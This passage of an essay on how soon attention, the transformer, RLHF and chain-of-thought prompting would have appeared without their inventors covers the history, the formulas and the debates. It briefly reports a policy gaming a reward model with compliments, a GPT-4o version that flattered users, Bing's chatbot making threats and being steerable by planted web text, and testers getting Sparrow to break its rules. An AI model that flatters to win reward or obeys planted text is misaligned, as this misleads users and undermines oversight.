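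A few days before Graves and colleagues, Jason Weston and two others at Facebook posted *Memory Networks*. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) describes memory networks as storing all the available facts and using attention to find them when giving an answer. But the original memory network picked the best-matching fact instead of taking a weighted average of all of them, and ordinary training cannot adjust that all-or-nothing choice. The original network is therefore a looser match, and a team with only this version would still have had to find the weighted average.

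In December 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published an email from Bahdanau about how the Montreal team found attention. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. His first idea, a pair of cursors moving through the two sentences, was too complicated for the five weeks he had left. He then remembered school translation exercises, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He let the network learn where to look, and this worked on the first attempt.

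Bahdanau wrote that he saw the paper by Graves and colleagues about six weeks after his own and recognised that they had reached the same idea independently. He did not think the idea would have waited much longer even if he, Graves and the others involved had not been working in the field. His testimony carries some weight because discoverers usually have reason to exaggerate their own importance, though an idea can seem much more obvious after ten years of use.

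The dates support him. Researchers had developed neural encoders and decoders for translation only in 2013 and 2014, so attention appeared soon after the problem it solved. Nine days after the Montreal paper, a team at Google posted its own large recurrent translator, which had the same bottleneck. The two discoveries of attention did have some common origins. In 2013 Graves had published a paper on a network that wrote text in realistic handwriting by sliding a soft window along the letters, and Bahdanau thought he might have read it while working on his design.

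The earlier history also suggests why nobody had needed attention sooner. Bengio and others published a neural language model in 2003, but its full impact came about a decade later, according to Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models*. As late as 2012, researchers complained that training such models took weeks even on moderately sized text collections. Measuring the delay from 2003 would make attention look eleven years overdue, but for most of that time few people could have trained a network that benefited from it.

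Bahdanau, who had added attention to a recurrent translator, also wrote that he had not foreseen it becoming the core operation of a network. He was one of the people who understood attention best, so the fact that he missed the step that led to the transformer is good evidence that this step was harder to see than attention itself.

### How close others were to the full design

Other researchers soon applied attention within a single text. In January 2016 Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh added self-attention to an LSTM, the most widely used recurrent network, so that it could refer back to earlier words as it read. In March 2017 Zhouhan Lin and colleagues summarised sentences with several sets of attention weights at once, which resembles the transformer's multiple heads. Their model also still used a recurrent network.

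A June 2016 paper by Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google was the transformer's closest forerunner in doing without recurrence. Its program used attention and small ordinary networks to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It did not generate text, and its basic version ignored word order. Uszkoreit co-wrote the paper, so it is part of the transformer's history rather than evidence of a rival. If we imagine the field without Google, we lose this paper too.

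Facebook was the most obvious rival. On 8 May 2017, five weeks before the transformer went online, Jonas Gehring and colleagues there posted a translator called ConvS2S. It had no recurrence, used position vectors and could train on all the words at once. It combined words within a sentence using *convolutions*, which mix each word with its near neighbours, and used attention only from the translation back to the original. The Facebook team could have produced something close to a transformer by replacing the convolutions with attention.

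Facebook's translator was also one of several attempts to get rid of step-by-step calculation. Vaswani and colleagues name two others based on convolutions, the Extended Neural GPU and ByteNet. In these convolutional designs, distant words take more steps to connect than neighbouring ones. In November 2016 researchers at the software company Salesforce had tried the quasi-recurrent network, which kept a simple recurrence but did most of its calculation for all words at once. Many capable people were therefore working on the problem that the transformer solved, but they were trying different solutions.

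Two papers that followed the transformer within months are not clear cases of independent discovery. SNAIL, a system for learning new tasks from a few examples, went online in July 2017, but that version relied on convolutions. The version with attention came later and cited the transformer. The paper on "non-local" networks for analysing video, which followed in November, also cited the transformer, and presented self-attention as one case of a more general operation inspired by an older method for cleaning up images. The image-processing route might have led to self-attention without the transformer, but neither paper shows when that would have happened.

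The censoring problem applies here too, because once the transformer was public, nobody had any reason to finish inventing it. The five-week gap between the Facebook translator and the transformer can't be used to estimate the lag either, because the Facebook paper came first and did not contain the full design.

### Did the idea exist in the early 1990s?

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that a form of the transformer dates from 1991. That year he described a slow network that learned to reprogram a fast one while it was running. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the slow network generates a key and a value for each input, multiplies them together and adds the result to the fast network's weights, which act as a short-term memory.

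Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is mathematically the same as a version of self-attention without softmax, apart from how the result is normalised. The sentence "Ana hurt herself" illustrates why. Without softmax or scaling, the scores 4, 0 and 2 serve directly as weights, and the result is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (2, 4) = (44, 8). The fast-weight method instead builds up a matrix as it reads:

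W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

With the keys and values above, the rows of W are (20, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 20, 8, 0). Multiplying W by the query (2, 0, 1, 0) also gives (44, 8).

W contains eight numbers however long the text is, whereas a transformer keeps every key and value. Items stored in W do not interfere if their keys are at right angles, but four dimensions allow at most four such keys, so a fifth word begins to interfere with the others. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes the same limit for linear attention in general. Softmax also lets one strong match dominate many weak ones, which helps a network retrieve a particular fact.

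akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts the link between Schmidhuber's design and the transformer, while stressing the decades of work that made such ideas practical at scale. That seems about right. Schmidhuber had an important part of the idea 26 years early, but not softmax attention, multiple heads or a stack of layers that could train on all words at once. The comparison with fast weights also became widely known only after others had developed linear attention from the transformer.

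Like Mendel's paper, the 1991 design had little effect for decades. Very few people in the 1990s had the computing power to benefit from a transformer, so the gap between 1991 and 2017 doesn't imply that the transformer could have waited another 26 years without its originators. But hardly anyone returned to fast weights between 2012 and 2017, which shows that researchers can leave a useful operation unused for several years after it becomes practical.

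### Would there have been nothing without it?

In 2021 a group of AI researchers and forecasters argued online about whether progress comes in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano had dismissed the switch from LSTMs to transformers as an example because the gain was not that large. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disagreed. Gwern said LSTM language models almost never exceeded 100 million parameters because larger ones improved too little to justify their cost. Without transformers, Gwern argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen poor results and given up, leaving other companies with nothing to imitate. Gwern concluded from the record of recurrent networks that nothing would have happened without transformers.

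Christiano replied that nobody can observe this, because it depends on what other researchers would have done instead. He asked whether Gwern was imagining that attention never caught on after 2014, or that machine translation researchers used it for years without anyone trying self-attention. Christiano thought Gwern could be right about the consequences of some such histories, but that they were too implausible to tell us much. He called Gwern's account a bad guess and offered to bet on related questions.

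The publication dates support Christiano on this point. Three teams had published forms of self-attention before the transformer, so preventing anyone from considering it would have meant removing many more people than the transformer's eight inventors. Some researchers had also built large recurrent models. In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues at Google described a network with LSTM layers and up to 137 billion parameters, although it used only a small fraction of them for each word. A company willing to pay for that would probably have kept looking for a better design.

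Gwern's argument is stronger as a claim about ordinary recurrent networks. If researchers had only enlarged the LSTMs of 2017, progress would probably have been much slower. It is unclear whether they would have found a better recurrent design, but later models provide some evidence.

In 2019 Stephen Merity built SHA-RNN, an LSTM with a single attention head, partly to show that the field could have developed in another direction. According to *language modeling on one gpu*, it needed 1.068 bits to encode each character of a standard Wikipedia text, while a transformer with twice as many parameters needed 0.99. However, another transformer did better with fewer parameters than SHA-RNN.

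Later designs solved the problem of parallel training more thoroughly. They use a recurrence of the form

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Two steps then combine into one of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 words, this takes about ten rounds in each direction instead of 1,024 steps in a row. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, uses this method, and its largest version matched transformers about twice its size. In 2024 Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and his colleagues introduced xLSTM, which also competed well with transformers at moderate sizes.

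These models show that good alternatives to the transformer were possible, and the algebra behind them was available long before 2017. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in *Were RNNs all we needed?*, a 2024 discussion thread, goes further and argues that the number of designs that roughly match the transformer proves that the choice of design isn't fundamental. But we can't tell from these models how soon anyone would have found them without the transformer. Their designers knew what performance to aim for and could borrow training methods developed for transformers, and xLSTM also used queries, keys and values. Even with the transformer as a guide, the work took six or seven years, and it could have taken longer without one.

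Gwern reviewed dozens of proposed improvements and found that, as of mid-2023, none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, in which three quarters of the layers use a descendant of fast weights and the rest use full attention. Such hybrids suggest that self-attention is hard to eliminate, but that a model may need much less of it than the 2017 design used.

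### What a delay would have cost

A lag of one year matters more if the best substitute is much worse. Estimates of the transformer's advantage based on the 2017 paper's results vary widely. On English to German, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU, while an ensemble of ConvS2S models scored 26.4 with 23 times as much training compute. On English to French, the smaller transformer used less compute than a single ConvS2S model but scored 38.1 to its 40.5. One participant in the 2021 discussion made several such comparisons and got estimates ranging from no compute saving to more than 300-fold.

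Two later studies compared language models more systematically. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results from 103 transformers and 127 other models. They estimated that the transformer improved performance about as much as using seven times the compute, with a plausible range of three to 46 times. This was equivalent to nearly two years of the field's progress in methods. They cautioned that the figure may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

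Gundlach and colleagues, who trained both kinds of network, also extrapolated the advantage to 2017 compute levels and got about 77-fold. We can convert their estimates to time by calculating how long growth in computing power would take to make up for the worse design. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an A-fold advantage takes ln(A) / ln(4.1) years to offset.

| Scale | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM | Years of compute growth needed to offset it |
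|---|---|---|
| Weaker models in the experiments | 7.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Stronger models in the experiments | 29-fold | 2.4 |
| Notable models of 2017 | 77-fold | 3.1 |
| Notable models of 2023 | 352-fold | 4.2 |

Based on the 2017 figure, a company that spent $1 million training an LSTM would have got a model no better than a transformer trained for $13,000. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the final row uses an early transformer and the others use a more modern one.

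These years are the progress the field would have lost if it had never found the transformer or a better substitute than the LSTM. A short delay would have mattered much less, because a laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2018 instead of 2017 would have gained most of the advantage immediately. The large-scale figures are also uncertain, because small errors in a trend measured on small models become large when the trend is extended to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have spent years tuning transformers and far less time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They also left out improved LSTMs such as xLSTM, which researchers might have developed sooner without transformers.

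Without the transformer, other improvements would not have filled the gap quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that improvements as large as the transformer are rare.

Self-attention's smaller advantage at low compute might have discouraged some groups from pursuing it, but it would not have stopped everyone. The smaller translation model took only twelve hours to train on eight chips, and it still beat every earlier system on English to German.

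### How long each part would have waited

The evidence supports different ranges of delay for attention, the full design and its large-scale use. These ranges are judgements based on the dates above, and cannot be as precise as a gap between two matching papers.

| Advance | Removed from history | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of attention | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | About seven weeks |
| Convincing demonstration of attention in translation | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | Three months to one year |
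| Full transformer design | The eight originators | Six months to two years |
| Full transformer design | All of Google | One to three years |
| Large-scale use in language models | The eight originators | Six months to three years |

For attention, the idea lag comes directly from the paper by Graves and colleagues. The demonstration lag is longer because they tested their network on simple exercises such as copying and sorting, so someone would still have had to apply the method to translation. A year seems enough for that, because many people were working on neural translation and it handled long sentences badly. If Graves had been missing too, the idea might also have taken up to a year.

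The full design could have followed within six months if the Facebook team or another group had tried replacing convolutions with self-attention. All the main parts were public by May 2017, and the experiment was cheap. The upper end allows for researchers continuing to improve convolutional and recurrent translators, as many were doing. Two years would be nearly as long as the time from attention to the transformer. Without Google, the wait would probably have been longer, because Parikh's paper and much of the relevant experience would also have been missing. A lag of more than three years is possible, but many competing teams would have had to overlook a cheap experiment with a large benefit.

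The date of large-scale use is the hardest to estimate. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, came three years after the transformer, so a design that arrived in 2018 could still have been ready for a similar model in 2020. Interest in training large language models was also growing independently of the transformer. ELMo, an LSTM trained on a large collection of text, improved results on many language tasks in early 2018, and its success would have encouraged a search for designs that scaled better. But OpenAI trained two smaller transformers before GPT-3, and the improvement from each model to the next helped justify the larger one. If the company had started two years later, it might have reached GPT-3's size two years later too, or it might have made up some of the time by starting with faster chips. A delay of three years would be likely only if the first substitutes for the transformer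 had worked well enough to stay in use but scaled poorly.

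## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model trained only to predict text may follow a question with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. RLHF trains the model further on people's judgements of what it writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all published assistants trained with RLHF in 2022, but all three employed people who had developed the method together, so their assistants are weak evidence that anyone else would have built one.

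### How people's choices become a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. A game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better, and RLHF learns a reward from these comparisons.

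*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the version that later assistants used with few changes. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. It then used three steps, which a team can repeat:

1. The model writes summaries of an online post, and people choose the better one in each pair.
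2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the summaries that people choose.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model, now called the *policy*, so that its summaries earn higher scores.

The reward model learns by predicting people's choices. If it gives answers A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

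Training reduces the *pairwise logistic loss*, which is large when the prediction was confident and wrong:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats the other)

Suppose the rewards are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the rewards slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap with an update about twice as large. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

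The policy may then find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, discouraged this with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward for answering prompt x with text y was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

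Suppose β is 0.1, and a sensible answer scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was originally. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, so the full reward is 1.70. A string of compliments might score 2.5, but if it has become 10,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.92 and the full reward is 1.58, which is lower than the sensible answer's.

### The idea before 2017

In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and rates what it does, and the program learns to predict the ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses comparisons instead of ratings. According to the survey, teams led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng introduced it independently in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and Cheng's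 paper, so the claim of independence comes partly from one of the discoverers.

Akrour's team developed its approach further in *APRIL* (2012) and in a 2014 paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as those two papers. The idea lag for RLHF without the 2017 team is therefore zero.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the approach worked with large neural networks. Akrour's experiments had involved small problems and systems with four degrees of freedom, and the reward depended on features the researchers had chosen by hand. Christiano's team trained programs to play Atari video games and to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each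 pair. They judged less than 1% of what each program did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The team also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program never got past the first level of one game, but it beat the standard method in a driving game because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

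The experiments also showed why people have to keep giving feedback. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Many groups could have afforded this work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the minimum wage. Lack of interest seems to have been a bigger obstacle. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using simulated judgements until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

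In July 2017, a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They did not cite the other paper, and they simulated human ratings by adding noise to automatic translation scores. Without Christiano's team, the field would still have had a plan for learning from people in 2017, but not a demonstration with real people at this scale.

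### The step to language models

Christiano wanted to use language models from the start. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with LSTMs, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. Anyone else with the same idea would also have had to wait for better language models.

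Researchers in Heidelberg trained a translation program on real human ratings before OpenAI published any language results. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked students to rate 800 translations, trained a network to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward. This improved the translations by more than one point on the BLEU scale. An earlier attempt with 148,000 ratings from users of a shopping site had failed, apparently because those ratings were unreliable.

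The Heidelberg paper cites Christiano's 2017 paper, so it is not a fully independent discovery. But members of the Heidelberg group had been training translation programs on simulated feedback since at least 2016, and wanted to find out whether real feedback would work as well. They would probably have run a similar experiment without Christiano's paper, perhaps a little later or without a separate reward model.

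In September 2019, about two weeks apart, two teams published work that trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries and then used it to train summarising programs. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, mostly from Darmstadt, trained their reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 summaries (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). Training it to compare pairs of summaries generally worked better than training it to predict the ratings directly. In a small test with 20 news articles, people rated summaries from the program trained with this reward higher for 75% of the articles, and summaries from one trained with the usual automatic reward higher for 15%.

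Ziegler's team at OpenAI called the Darmstadt paper concurrent work. It does not cite Christiano's 2017 paper, but three of its authors, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, had cited that paper a year earlier, so the missing citation does not show that the discovery was independent. Their *APRIL* (2018), which shares its name with Akrour's method, had already learned a ranking of summaries from people's preferences and used it to guide reinforcement learning. Their *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) then added a neural network. The two-week gap is good evidence of how soon someone else would have applied the approach to summaries once the 2017 paper existed, but not of how soon that would have happened without it.

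The two September papers also differed in what they trained. The Darmstadt researchers used reinforcement learning to train only the part of their program that selected sentences from an article. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a general language model, and also had it continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Someone with only the Darmstadt paper would still have had to apply the method to a general model.

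The drift penalty came from outside OpenAI, and Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Natasha Jaques and co-workers. By July 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on preferences inferred from conversations with people (*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*). By that autumn, every main part of RLHF for language models had appeared outside OpenAI, though no outside team had combined them all.

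OpenAI's first attempt at summaries was not very convincing either. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and people liked its summaries less than the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of the workers hired to compare summaries had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On summaries of online posts, the researchers' own choices matched the workers' only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

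Stiennon and colleagues solved most of these problems a year later. Their model, with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. September 2020 is therefore a better date than September 2019 for the convincing demonstration in a language model. A rival would have needed both the formulas and careful supervision of the people making the comparisons.

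### Three laboratories with the same people

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the method from summaries to general requests, applying it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. According to *a kinder gentler language model*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, people rated the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters above those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Because the original GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, this comparison does not show how much RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning.

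In December 2021 Anthropic described an assistant that relied on a prompt, or on training that imitated the prompt's effect, and separately studied models of people's preferences. It published an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, a month after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind published GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations, in March 2022, and Sparrow, a general chatbot, in September. In tests, people trying to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time, and about three times as often with DeepMind's earlier chatbot.

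These dates are as close together as those of many famous multiple discoveries, but much of the closeness is due to researchers moving between labs. Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving started OpenAI's project on fine-tuning language models in 2018, moved to DeepMind, and co-wrote the papers on GopherCite and Sparrow. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021.

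| Work | Connection to the 2017 team | Separate discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in Heidelberg, 2018 | Cited its paper, but had an older project of its own | Partly |
| Summaries in Darmstadt, 2018–2019 | Cited its paper in 2018 | Partly |
| OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT, 2019–2022 | Several of the same people | No |
| Anthropic's RLHF assistant, 2022 | Amodei and Brown | No |
| DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, 2022 | Irving, and DeepMind's own share in the 2017 paper | No |

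None of the assistants counts as a separate discovery of RLHF, but they show that OpenAI's InstructGPT team was replaceable in 2022, since Anthropic would have published a similar assistant a month later. If we remove everyone behind the 2017 and 2019 papers, we lose all the assistants in the table.

### The dispute over whether it would have happened anyway

Christiano wrote his 2023 essay partly to answer the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time. He also argued that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that it would also become more certain that somebody would develop it.

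In a later footnote, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But neither is an estimate of how much later RLHF would have arrived without its originators. RLHF could have come two years later and delayed powerful AI by only days, if supervised fine-tuning had provided most of the same benefits in the meantime.

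Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where the essay appeared, disagreed. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no unconnected laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between them. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's assistants had also appeared by then, but Irving's role makes them poor counterexamples.

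Habryka's argument about ChatGPT was weaker. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was designed for conversation and far easier for the public to use. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The absence of unconnected RLHF systems can also support Christiano's side. OpenAI published a working recipe in 2020, so other companies did not need to discover one. If they left it unused for two years, they probably saw little need for it before they had a model good enough to sell as an assistant. Once they had such a model, they might have looked for a similar method.

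Christiano also argued that someone at OpenAI would have built it. John Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and his team had made ChatGPT. He had also led the work on the algorithm that Ziegler's team used to train its policy. Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman shared Christiano's concern with safety. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that Christiano had not influenced. Schulman is a plausible replacement for Christiano only if OpenAI still exists.

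In February 2023 Habryka cited the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as an apparent test of whether supervised training could replace RLHF. The chatbot had produced threats and insults in some long conversations, and Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training could not produce a viable product and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the chatbot. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, and that supervised training could do much better. For example, Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, but an OpenAI model and a Google model trained without RLHF did not.

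The Bing case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods. The chatbot also searched the web, so users could influence it by planting text for it to find. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five exchanges, which required no new training. But in discussing the case, one participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly while preventing many more bad ones. A company worried about its reputation may care most about the worst answers, which tests of average quality hardly measure.

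Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research meant to justify his early work on RLHF, such as having models debate each other to help people judge difficult answers, did not work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the ones needed. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches suited to small models. Demonstrating RLHF two or three years early was worth much less to these researchers because they could not build on it immediately.

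### How good the substitute was

OpenAI's products are some of the best evidence for Christiano's view. Before November 2022, the main instruction-following models it sold used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. One of them was text-davinci-002. OpenAI's model list, reproduced in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes it as having "similar capabilities" to its successor, text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that found a real but modest difference.

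However, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on outputs that people had given the highest possible rating, so it depended on human feedback even without a reward model. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different text. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning added little to average quality, but not that human judgements were unnecessary.

In May 2023, researchers at Meta ran a purer test by fine-tuning a model, LIMA, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no human preference data. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. LIMA started from a newer model, so better pretraining probably explains some of this result. Even so, a company could have offered a useful assistant without RLHF by then.

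Other results favour learning from comparisons. Stiennon's small RLHF model wrote better summaries than a supervised model ten times its size. A company using a larger model to make up that difference would have paid roughly ten times as much to run it. In December 2021, Anthropic's researchers found that models trained on people's rankings were much better at telling good answers from bad ones than models trained by imitation, and that the advantage often grew with model size.

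Later work separated the comparisons from the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, starts from the fact that the best policy under the drift penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

We can turn this around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

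The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the pairwise formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the original model. Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model and no trial and error. In the Stanford team's experiments, this method controlled the sentiment of texts better than RLHF did and matched or improved on RLHF in summaries and short dialogues.

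Meta used reinforcement learning for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, but for Llama 3 in 2024 it chose direct preference optimisation, which needed less computing and worked better in its tests. The reinforcement learning in RLHF was therefore easier to replace than Habryka's argument implies, though the new method still relies on human comparisons. We cannot say when direct preference optimisation would have appeared without RLHF, because its inventors derived it from the RLHF reward. But the formula for pairwise comparisons dates from 1952, and in 2019 another team had already used a reward learned from people to train a chatbot by supervised learning.

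By 2025 reinforcement learning had become more important again, partly because companies were using it to train models on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers without people comparing outputs. Developers still used human preferences too. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned mainly from automatic checks, but its final training stage also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

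This later practice counts somewhat against Christiano's claim that supervised fine-tuning was nearly as good, since leading companies kept paying for preference data when they had plenty of good examples to imitate. But his claim was about the models of 2022. It is fairly convincing for their average answers, and less so for their behaviour when users tried to provoke bad ones.

### How long RLHF would have waited

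The ranges below are judgements. Those for the wider group are based on losing only its work on human feedback. Brown and Amodei also led the work on GPT-3, and losing that would have delayed every chatbot that followed.

| Advance | Removed from history | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of learning a reward from comparisons | The 2017 team | None |
| Demonstration with large networks and real people | The 2017 team | Six to 18 months |
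| Convincing demonstration in a general language model | OpenAI's language team of 2018–2020 | Six months to two years |
| Convincing demonstration in a general language model | Everyone behind the 2017 and 2019 OpenAI papers | One to three years |
| Wide use of RLHF or a close equivalent in products | Everyone behind the 2017 and 2019 OpenAI papers | Six months to two years |

The Heidelberg experiment of May 2018 is the best guide to how long the demonstration with real people would have waited. It came 11 months after the 2017 paper, although it concerned translation instead of games and robots. The upper estimate allows for the help that the Heidelberg group got from reading about Christiano's work.

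Without OpenAI's language team, DeepMind would have been the most likely replacement, since Leike and Shane Legg had worked on the 2017 paper there and the company was training very large models by 2020. Without the wider group, mainly the university teams in Darmstadt, Heidelberg and Massachusetts would have remained. They had the ideas and some of the experience, but they would have needed a company to lend them a large model and pay for many more comparisons. A three-year delay would have moved the demonstration to late 2023, by which time many companies had strong models and an obvious reason to make them more helpful.

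Because of that growing demand, the lag for products is shorter than the longest lag for the demonstration. Companies could have sold assistants based on supervised fine-tuning in 2022, as OpenAI did, and learned from users' complaints what to fix. Collecting people's preferences between two answers is a natural next step for a company that already has millions of users. The first assistants would probably have arrived no more than about six months late, though they would have given more bad answers.

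## Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training, so anyone with access to a large enough language model could have discovered it. Players of a text adventure game did so in July 2020, 18 months before the Google paper that made the method famous. Researchers later trained models to reason this way without special prompts, which led to the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

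### Why writing out the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. When an ordinary prompt showed a similar problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

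Writing out steps helps partly because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Reynolds and McDonell point out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that if the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must solve the whole problem in a single pass through the network. Writing the steps first gives it many passes and lets it use its earlier results.

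Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) explains the gain with a simple calculation. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. For five steps:

0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

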